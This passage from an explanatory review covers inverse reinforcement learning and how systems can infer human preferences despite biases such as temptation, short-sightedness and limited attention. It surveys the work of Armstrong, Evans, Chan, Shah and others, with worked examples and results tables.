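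The commenter then suggested also requiring the reward to be simple, but noticed that this tends to pick out simple side effects of what people do, such as increasing entropy. Someone replied by asking what "good at getting the reward" would mean in practice. Human activity might be making a terrible future more likely than random activity would, through effects no one yet understands. A system that assumed people were good at getting the reward would then have to infer that they want that future.

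Another commenter argued that they had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, and that this was enough to reject a reward function that favoured stabbing. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but argued that a great many simpler than the true one would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the true reward function by hand. The commenter answered that each example rules out a large share of the candidates at once, and proposed scoring each planner-reward pair on four things: how well it predicts behaviour, how highly the reward rates what people actually do, how simple the planner is, and how simple the reward is. The greedy pair gets the best possible score on the first two, and its planner is very simple. Only the penalty on complicated rewards counts against it, so the answer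 would depend on how heavily the engineer weighted that penalty.

Much of this disagreement is about how many bits beyond the policy it takes to pick out the sensible pair, which nobody has measured. If it takes k bits, then k human judgements are enough when each one halves the remaining candidates, as with the questions in active learning, but it could take vastly more if each one removes a single candidate. Armstrong has said that the result was only ever an obstacle to get around, not a reason to abandon inverse reinforcement learning. The commenter's approach would get around it if k is small and suitable examples exist.

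### Looking inside the person, or reading what they write

The theorems assume that the learner sees only what people do. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper considers what the learner could infer from how people decide. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chance of winning from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging it from his behaviour. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but in this hand they lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's algorithm and saw that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. If it estimates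 the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, we would conclude that she wants to flatter Bob.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain's variables aren't labelled. Even if we fully understand an agent's algorithm, we may not be able to tell what the agent values. Armstrong's essay describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent may have wanted to press the first button and been overridden, it may always have wanted to press the second and been set free, or the switch may change what it enjoys. A commenter proposed checking whether the switch reduces the agent's evolutionary fitness, which would suggest that it had damaged the agent. But this assumes that people want whatever increases their fitness, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that they certainly don't.

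Written language looks more promising, because people constantly describe their own preferences and lapses. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possibilities. In the hopeful one, programmers label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias. The system learns from these roughly what a preference is, and can then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as real information about people's values. In the bleak one, the system treats a psychology paper as just more behaviour. It learns that someone wrote the words, and could have predicted that they would, but it has no more reason to take them at face value than we have with a dishonest politician's speech.

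Which possibility is real depends partly on how different biases are from preferences. Armstrong suspects that some biases are very close to preferences, and considers anchoring formally similar to a matter of taste. *Three anchorings* gives three cases in which a difference in one detail makes chocolates sell for different prices. One price difference clearly reflects a bias, another clearly a preference, and the third is debatable. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect the two differently. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, for example. The cake eater's disapproval of their own cake eating would be some evidence of temptation, but a learner has to assume that what they approve of is closer to their values than what they do. The commenter granted that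 some explicit labelling of biases would still be necessary, but hoped the comparison would reduce it.

### If it's impossible, how do people do it?

People work out what others want all the time, and the others often confirm that they got it right. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong accepts this and explains it by shared assumptions. Suppose each person has a mental faculty E for estimating preferences from a record of behaviour. Evolution has made these faculties much alike, so when two people, H and J, watch a third, K, their estimates roughly agree. K applies the same faculty to K's own inner history and gets a similar answer:

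E_H(K's behaviour) ≈ E_J(K's behaviour) ≈ E_K(K's inner history)

Observers do agree, but their agreement depends on what they have in common as well as on the behaviour. Armstrong expects it to weaken between cultures, and to fail for people who have radically altered themselves or for merged human-AI minds.

A commenter on *Is my result wrong* replied that the same reasoning would prove that computers don't have files. A physicist could simulate every particle in a laptop without mentioning files, and the simulation wouldn't determine which patterns count as files. Yet files exist in any sense we care about, and a loose rule such as "files are what the file viewer shows" identifies them well enough. The commenter suggested that values are, similarly, whatever people's actions serve better than most alternative actions would. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who concludes that people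 have no values. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the rule for identifying values is itself a normative assumption, and the greedy pair satisfies it.

Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. Suppose a company wants to detect clickbait, which Armstrong treats as articles that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read. The programmers collect examples, train a network and adjust its settings until the results look right. This feels like ordinary debugging, but the clicks show only what people did, so the programmers are deciding which clicks were mistakes when they choose the examples and judge the results. Armstrong doesn't object to this, since most people would judge similarly. However, the system may learn the programmers' verdicts on familiar cases without learning the judgement behind them, so it is likely to do badly on unfamiliar articles,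 or with readers whose judgements differ from the programmers'.

This also bears on the complaint that no one would build a system that considered perverse planners. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that the paper contains no evidence from human subjects, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward. That is fair for tasks like driving, where an engineer can check the result. However, more plausible planners can cause trouble too. In a discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one commenter imagined a system that correctly infers that someone would rather drink less coffee but keeps drinking it out of weakness. A similar system might infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it, since anyone who did try it would then act as if they wanted it. Both inferences treat people's current behaviour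 as a mistake without assuming that they systematically seek out what they hate.

Engineers avoid the impossibility by allowing only certain planners. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who infers a hidden reward from human feedback has made such a restriction, stated or not. The restriction need not require noisy rationality from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), covers demonstrators who are still learning. In one version the demonstrator is *no-regret*, meaning that their average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. In another, their behaviour converges to noisy rationality. The researchers prove that some methods of inferring the reward then come with guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Someone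 who learned in this sense could not keep choosing the worse dinner on most evenings forever, so the assumption excludes both the perverse chooser and a temptation that never fades. If the person's temptation does last, a learner relying on this assumption will conclude that they prefer cake.

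## Writing down a model of the demonstrator's mistakes

A builder can account for a temptation that never fades by writing it into the behavioural model as a formula and having the learner infer the temptation's unknown strength together with the person's values. The formula is a normative assumption because it fixes in advance which choices can count as mistakes. Given this formula, the learner can infer much of the rest from the demonstrations.

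### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may be wrong about the facts and who may discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. People who discount like this change their minds as time passes. With k = 1 and time in days, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (discounted values of 3.44 and 3.23), but after 30 days they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day (100 and 55).

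For example, suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 when someone eats it and −6 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 and then 6. The café is better overall, by 8 to 4. The shortest route to it passes a doughnut shop one step before the end. With k = 1, the two options look like this from five steps before the shop:

- doughnut: 10/6 − 6/7 ≈ 0.81
- café: 2/7 + 6/8 ≈ 1.04

At the door of the shop, they look like this:

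- doughnut: 10 − 6/2 = 7
- café: 2/2 + 6/3 = 3

A *naive* planner doesn't foresee the change, sets off for the café and ends up eating a doughnut. A *sophisticated* planner foresees it and takes a route that avoids the shop. That route is one step longer, but at the outset it is worth 2/8 + 6/9 ≈ 0.92, which is still more than the doughnut is worth.

Formally, the value of taking action a in state s, as judged from d steps earlier, is

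EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ],

and people choose among actions by noisy rationality. The two planners differ only in how they predict their own next action, a′. The naive planner expects to choose it with today's priorities, at delay d + 1, while the sophisticated planner expects to choose it at delay 0, as will really happen.

Evans and colleagues used a program that assigns a probability to every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and planner type on a grid, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. When a person takes the shortest route towards the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way, the program infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut, because they headed for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut on the way.

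The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the character go to the café twice rated several explanations of a third trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the character ended up with a doughnut, and avoiding temptation highest when the character made the detour. Another 71 people, who had not seen the earlier trips, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or simple preferences. The program's three most probable types of explanation matched theirs for both trips.

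In the last experiment, 50 people saw a character choose doughnuts twice and take the detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Even so, a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts, which about half of the people rejected.

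The characters were fictional, so the experiments could test only whether the program agreed with human judges. That agreement is still relevant, since the missing normative assumptions have to come from human judgement. This kind of model is worth considering when the builder already knows which failings matter and the demonstrations include behaviour that reveals them, such as the detour, without which two doughnuts would just look like a taste for doughnuts.

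### Planning for someone without their impatience

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* works through a similar case at a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 a step later, and enjoying the results is worth 30 a step after that. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. A resolute person, who sticks to the original plan, exercises anyway. A naive person pays and goes home, and a sophisticated person never buys the membership. All three have the same values and discount the future in the same way, so a builder who gets the discounting right can still infer the wrong values by assuming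 the wrong type of planner.

The paper also proves that, even with the correct behavioural model, a learner can't infer enough about the reward of someone who discounts non-exponentially to identify the right policy. In the gym example, suppose a second person gets 1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the results. For both people, buying is worth 1 more than going home at the start, and exercising is worth 1 less than going home after that, so if both are naive they act identically, even in how often they slip. Without discounting, the first person would gain 13 by buying the membership and exercising, and might welcome a push to exercise, while the second does best to buy the membership and go home. An assistant that models impatience so that it can plan without it can't tell from their behaviour which of the two it is helping.

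Impatience itself is also hard to measure. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study people who discount everything after the present by an extra factor, on top of an ordinary discount factor, and who foresee that they will keep doing so. The researchers find that choices usually determine both factors, but that precise estimates are hard to get. The assumptions economists use to separate the factors don't capture reversals well, even though reversals are the defining feature of this bias. A hyperbolic model is therefore most useful when the recordings show people making plans and abandoning them, and when there is other evidence of how much the delayed results matter to them.

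### Biases that reveal more than good decisions do

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared many biases within one framework in *Human irrationality*. An optimal planner can find the value V of each state by repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], summing over s′.

The researchers built eight biased planners by altering one part of this formula at a time.

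| Part altered | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average weighted towards better actions | Noisy rationality |
| Probabilities | Each raised to the power n, then rescaled | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities | Increased for good outcomes or for bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Logarithm of gains and losses, with extra weight on losses | Loss aversion |
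| Sum of present and future reward | Partly replaced by the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discounting | A lower γ, a cut-off after h steps, or a hyperbolic curve | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

They then simulated demonstrators in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the learner the correct behavioural model. They scored it by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the learner do better than it did with an optimal demonstrator. With the longest demonstrations, of 30 steps, the best results came from optimism, followed by the altered probabilities with n = 0.1 and by noisy rationality with β = 10. (A value of n that low is the reverse of an illusion of control, because the person treats all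 possible outcomes as almost equally likely.)

A test with a simulated car shows why a demonstrator's biases can help a learner infer its values. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they rewarded speed, so a learner that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The log loss was 1.38 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.82 when it planned five, and 0.69 when it planned three. The far-sighted driver merged between two other cars under all four reward functions, so its driving revealed almost nothing about which one it had. The short-sighted drivers also merged there unless they valued speed highly enough, in which case they made the mistake of going off the road to overtake.

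Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments with one state and two actions, an optimal policy gives no information about which of many reward functions is true, while a noisily rational policy identifies it exactly. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

### When the learner assumes the wrong bias

These gains require a correct model of the bias. When the learner assumed that every biased demonstrator was noisily rational, it did far worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. Log loss heavily penalises misplaced confidence. With two possible rewards, giving them equal odds results in a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while putting 99% probability on the wrong one results in a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

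In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward is not much larger, because the walk would otherwise be unlikely. Seeing more walks like this would increase its confidence in that conclusion.

An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of the harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, as did a learner that confused a low discount factor with a fixed horizon. Identifying the type of bias therefore deserves more of a builder's effort than estimating its exact strength. A builder who suspects a strong bias but can't identify it may do better to keep the prior.

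All of these demonstrators were simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the learner inferred. Each had only one bias, whereas real people have several, and the learner's error could be larger when biases interact.

### Limited attention and foresight

Some mistakes come from sensible planning with part of the world left out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who notice only some of the objects around them and plan as if the others weren't there. The probability that a driver attends to a set of objects C rises exponentially with

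(value of the resulting plan in the real world) − (number of objects in C) + (bias towards C).

The first two terms describe an efficient use of limited attention. The bias covers habits, such as ignoring ice after years of driving in a warm climate. Here the learner is given the reward and infers the bias. The model therefore suits applications such as driver assistance, where the system can assume that the driver wants to arrive safely and has to infer what they overlook.

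Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 short drives each. The estimates were accurate for the tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a penalty of 10 if hit, and less accurate for the tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a penalty of 100. The danger of hitting a parked car usually outweighs the bias, so the driver pays attention anyway and drives like an unbiased driver. This makes a bias about something important harder to detect in ordinary driving, though a strong enough one could still cause a crash. They also assume that drivers attend to the same objects throughout a drive, which is unrealistic for long drives.

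How far ahead people plan can also change from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learn a single reward and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of the reward after that. They then fit a rule that mixes the policies according to the current state. They tested the method on data from 52 people guiding a simulated pedestrian across roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in episodes not used for training.

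| Method | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth of foresight throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Behaviour cloning predicted best, so a builder who only needs predictions has no reason to use the new method, which takes about four times as much computing time to train as the standard one. Its advantage should lie in the reward it infers, but we can't tell from the data whether that reward is more accurate, because nobody measured what the participants wanted. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, only slightly below the correlations between repeated runs of the new method, which were about 0.80 and 0.87.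 Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of how people pursue the reward.

Kim and colleagues checked the inferred depths against questionnaires. Inferred depth varied less in more anxious pedestrians (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores in the game. On the highway, inferred depth increased more near another car in more impulsive people. That correlation was 0.42 after the same adjustment, but the depth measure varied considerably between training runs. An experiment that put the same people under more and less time pressure would be a better test.

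### Demonstrators who are still learning

A new customer at a restaurant makes a different kind of mistake, because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study demonstrators who are still learning in this way, with an observer who sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can work out which choice is best but not how much better it is than the others.

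The proof of the first half is short. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, let r\* be the reward of the best dish, and suppose that the person's total regret over T evenings is at most f(T):

Σ (r\* − R(a_t)) ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T approaches 0 as T grows.

On each evening, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the person ate the evening before and 0 for everything else. An assistant that maximises this prediction serves yesterday's dish. On the first evening it serves any dish, b. Its total regret is

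(r\* − R(b)) + Σ (r\* − R(a_{t−1})), summing from t = 2 to T.

The first term is at most 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. The sum is the person's regret over the first T − 1 evenings, which is at most f(T) because cumulative regret never decreases. So the assistant's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). If f(T) = √T, the assistant's regret over 10,000 evenings is at most 101, or about 0.01 per evening.

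This assistant only copies what the person did the day before, and the reward it uses contains no other information. No observer can guarantee learning much more than that. Someone who orders cake every evening has no regret if cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and also none if both are worth ½. These two reward functions, written as the points (1, 0) and (½, ½), are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over T evenings, the total error is therefore at least 0.35T for one of the two, even if the observer changes its estimate every evening.

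The observer can learn more if the person's choices converge to noisy rationality with a known β, because the person then keeps choosing the worse dishes at rates that depend on the dishes' values. The observer can estimate the differences in value by applying the logarithm from the cake-and-salad example to all the choices so far.

Suppose a person picks each dish half the time for 100 evenings and then chooses cake 70% of the time. With β = 1, the true difference is 0.85. The estimate rises from 0.41 after 200 evenings to 0.75 after 1,000 and 0.84 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error about the rewards grows no faster than √T, the observer's average error also approaches zero. Their error bound grows in inverse proportion to how often the person picks the least-chosen option, so the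 observer may take very long to learn the value of a dish the person rarely orders. A similar guarantee for predicting the person's choice probabilities remains a conjecture.

Vanishing regret is the safer assumption for a service that only has to recommend someone's favourite among familiar options. If the favourite might run out, the service must also rank the other options, so its builder has to assume something like noisy rationality. Both versions assume that the person's values stay fixed while they learn, which isn't true of a diner who acquires a taste for olives.

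### Limiting the mistakes without describing them

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the builder specify only an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than a formula for the mistakes. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise any limit could be met by shrinking all the rewards.

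Suppose the person who picks cake on 70% of evenings has a limit of 0.1 on their average loss. If salad is better, they lose 0.7 × (r_salad − r_cake) on average, so salad can be at most 0.14 better. If cake is better, they lose 0.3 × (r_cake − r_salad), so cake can be at most 0.33 better. They could therefore prefer either dish, whereas under noisy rationality, their choices would imply that they prefer cake. Suppose a second person with the same tastes picks cake on 95% of evenings and has a limit of 0.04. Combining both people's choices, salad can be at most 0.04 better, while cake can still be up to 0.33 better.

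Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators' skills together cover enough of the task, the set can shrink to rewards under which the true best policy is optimal, even if no single demonstrator comes close to that policy. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the inferred reward, the true best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. A standard maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored any given shortcut.

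They also fine-tuned a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated experts, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five experts, the learned score ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Some uninformative rewards, such as the same reward for everything, satisfy every limit. The method therefore also needs a policy that the builder believes is much worse than the demonstrators', and it picks the reward that separates the two most clearly. The method is reasonable for a team of specialists whose skill someone has tested independently. But for values in general, nobody can measure how far a person falls short without already knowing what they value. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking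 performance. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and adding more demonstrators cannot restore it.

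## Learning the demonstrator's mistakes from data and human judgement

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests whether a neural network can learn how a demonstrator plans, including the demonstrator's mistakes. The paper uses an example to show the danger of fixing the type of mistake in advance. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that modeled all mistakes as hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

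### Two ways to learn a planner

Their network takes an environment and a reward function as input, and outputs the probability of each action in each state. Its layers imitate value iteration, which finds an optimal policy by repeating the Bellman update, but training can change the details so that the network makes systematic planning mistakes. Gradient descent can match the output to the demonstrator's behaviour by adjusting the network while the rewards are fixed, or the rewards while the network is fixed.

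One algorithm starts with tasks where the demonstrator's reward function is already known. It trains a network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from those rewards, then freezes the network. For each remaining task, it searches for the reward function that makes the frozen network reproduce what the demonstrator did.

The other algorithm works without known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and uses this network to make an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour more closely.

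Both algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That doesn't rule out the perverse chooser, so each needs a further assumption to avoid the impossibility result. One uses known rewards for some tasks, which rule out the perverse chooser because it would predict the wrong behaviour in those tasks. The other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Its training starts from an optimal planner and is unlikely to end up at one that does the opposite.

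A known reward can help separate the cake eater's values from temptation. If they choose cake over salad on 70% of evenings, we can infer only that the true difference in value plus the pull of temptation is 0.85. Suppose we also offer them two slices of the same cake, one on the table and one in the kitchen, and they pick the one in sight 82% of the time. If the slices are worth the same, the temptation is ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5, so salad is worth about 0.65 more than cake. This relies on the normative assumption that seeing the cake adds nothing to its value. We must also assume that the sight of cake has the same pull when the alternative is salad.

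### Results with simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who planned only a few steps ahead, and two who overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Each also had a noisy version. The algorithms received 8,000 policies per demonstrator, and the algorithm that used known rewards was also given those for 7,000 of the policies.

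For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational planner, then inferred rewards assuming the demonstrator planned the same way. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent earned by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| Behavioural model | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
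| Assumed noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned from an optimal starting point | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned without that starting point | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Much of the benefit of learning came from not having to know whether the demonstrator was noisy. Without noise, assuming the demonstrator was optimal worked just as well. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because the score depends mainly on finding the best square, which even a biased demonstrator reveals by eventually going there. The clearest sign that a network had learned a bias came from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards scored about 99%, while assuming noisy rationality and learning from an optimal starting point both scored about 76%.

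The last row of the table illustrates the impossibility result. The network and inferred rewards together predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids without the optimal starting point and 64% with it, even though the rewards inferred without it were almost worthless.

### The cost of approximate planning

Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed because the network could only approximate planning. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98%, while both learned planners scored below 90%. They concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

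Their detailed results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averaged 96% on these, even though its model was wrong for five of the six. But it averaged only 48% on the noisy demonstrators and 72% overall, well below the learned planners. The researchers recommended combining flexible learning with what we already know about human biases.

Later work avoided much of this problem by not using a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same kind of grids, the network scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator and matched or beat the earlier known-reward algorithm in every condition.

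They also prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. This is a sensible target because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so

E[V_R(π)] = V_{E[R]}(π).

The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore also earns the most on average across the possible ones.

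In one of their robot simulations, an arm reached towards the mirror image of its real goal, and the network still learned to infer the real goal. This resembles the perverse chooser, and known rewards were enough to get the sign of the reward right. In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the destination. On a scale from 0 (the object's starting distance from the destination) to 1 (the destination itself), a robot trained on the inferred reward averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward.

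These results required a lot of labelled data, usually 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. When the demonstrations merely circled the wrong place, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 states each reduced the score on the harder task from 0.78 to 0.02. The robot also sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward when it reached states unlike the labelled ones. The method assumes that people will behave the same way when it is used as they did during training, and all its demonstrators so far have been programs.

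### Shah's later view

In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Shah expressed doubts about several parts of the earlier work. Shah said that starting from an optimal planner was just the first idea Shah had tried, and that penalising departures from optimal planning might be easier to control. Shah had also expected known rewards to help much more than they did.

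The assumption that people plan the same way across environments is hard to state precisely, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. In practice, the researchers used one network for all environments and relied on its bias towards simplicity.

Shah had also come to view noisy rationality more favorably as a default when the biases are unknown, even though assuming it tends to make systematic mistakes look like preferences. Shah did not expect the paper to matter for aligning very capable AI, and thought a helpful system would get most of its information by reading, surveying people and checking its plans with them.

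### Getting data from real people

With real people, experimenters have to find tasks where the rewards are known. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants the prize, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. The experimenter can then know the relative rewards without knowing how much the person values money. But this relies on another normative assumption, that good decisions maximize expected value, which someone who dislikes gambling might reject.

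Behavioural data are plentiful. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) fits a model called CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 psychology experiments. In 47 of 62 studies, CORE predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices. Simulations with CORE also reproduced 50 of 67 effects reported in the original studies.

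CORE outputs the probability of each button press but contains no reward function for the person, so it doesn't show which presses were errors. Models trained to predict what people say in surveys or on social media, such as some of those described in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), have the same limitation.

When an experiment pays participants for points, the rewards are known, so a builder could learn a planner from the participants' choices and payoffs. That planner would be difficult to apply to other tasks. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and someone who explores slot machines inefficiently might choose a career sensibly. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects and missed the influence of wording on responses to moral dilemmas.

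Language models could provide cheaper data by standing in for people, but they have biases of their own. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that the leading models of 2024 predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared how simulated and real users rated chatbots. The simulated users matched some human preferences about the text, but greatly exaggerated people's tendency to favour answers in certain positions on the screen. A planner trained on simulated people might therefore learn the simulator's biases instead of people's.

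### Using people's judgements of one another

Armstrong has proposed getting the missing assumptions from how people judge each other's aims and errors. In the poker example, Alice may have called because she wanted Bob's money or because she wanted to flatter him by losing. Most of us would try to find out which by watching her in other situations. If she saw Bob's cards and folded because his hand was better, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

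But a perverse planner that wanted to flatter Bob could act in exactly the same way. We don't consider that explanation because we assume people who know how to get what they want usually try to get it. Armstrong wants to extract assumptions like this from people and give them to the learner. These assumptions would be more useful than one person's values because they would also help the learner infer everyone else's. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest, since a system could then draw on the psychological literature for the rest.

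However, judgements are also behaviour, so the learner still needs an assumption about which judgements to trust. Armstrong accepts that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but thinks both are possible.

People's judgements also conflict. Besides the cultural differences described earlier, the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values, and people often fail to notice their own biases. In a small example from the interview with Filan, Shah suggested that a system watching someone eat cake should allow for a bias towards short-term pleasure. Filan objected that people can care about how long they live and still reasonably eat some cake, and Shah agreed.

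Such disagreements can determine what a system does. Suppose an assistant is choosing between the two explanations of the cake eater's dinners, with cake worth 0.85 more than salad under noisy rationality and 0.65 less under temptation. It sets the probability of temptation by polling a group of judges. If 70% of them call the cake a lapse, the average difference is

0.7 × (−0.65) + 0.3 × 0.85 = −0.20,

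and the assistant orders salad. If only 30% of another group call it a lapse, the average is 0.40 and the assistant orders cake. More dinners wouldn't change either answer, so someone has to decide which group to ask, or whether the person's own opinion should outweigh both.

### Letting a language model identify mistakes

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put a version of this idea into practice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model using a reward inferred from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers usually assume noisy rationality with the same β for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead have another language model estimate the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

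β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ determines how much suspicion it takes to discount a choice, and k determines how sharply β falls as D passes θ. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

Suppose people prefer a biased answer to a sound one three times out of four. With a fixed β, the best fit is

β(r_sound − r_biased) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1.

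Changing a shared β affects the size of the reward difference but not its sign, so the biased answer always gets the higher reward. If β varies across choices, the sound answer gets the higher reward once its supporters' choices have more than three times the β of the others.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three to one. On the larger of two datasets, the resulting model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β and 42.4% before either kind of training. The improvement depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%.

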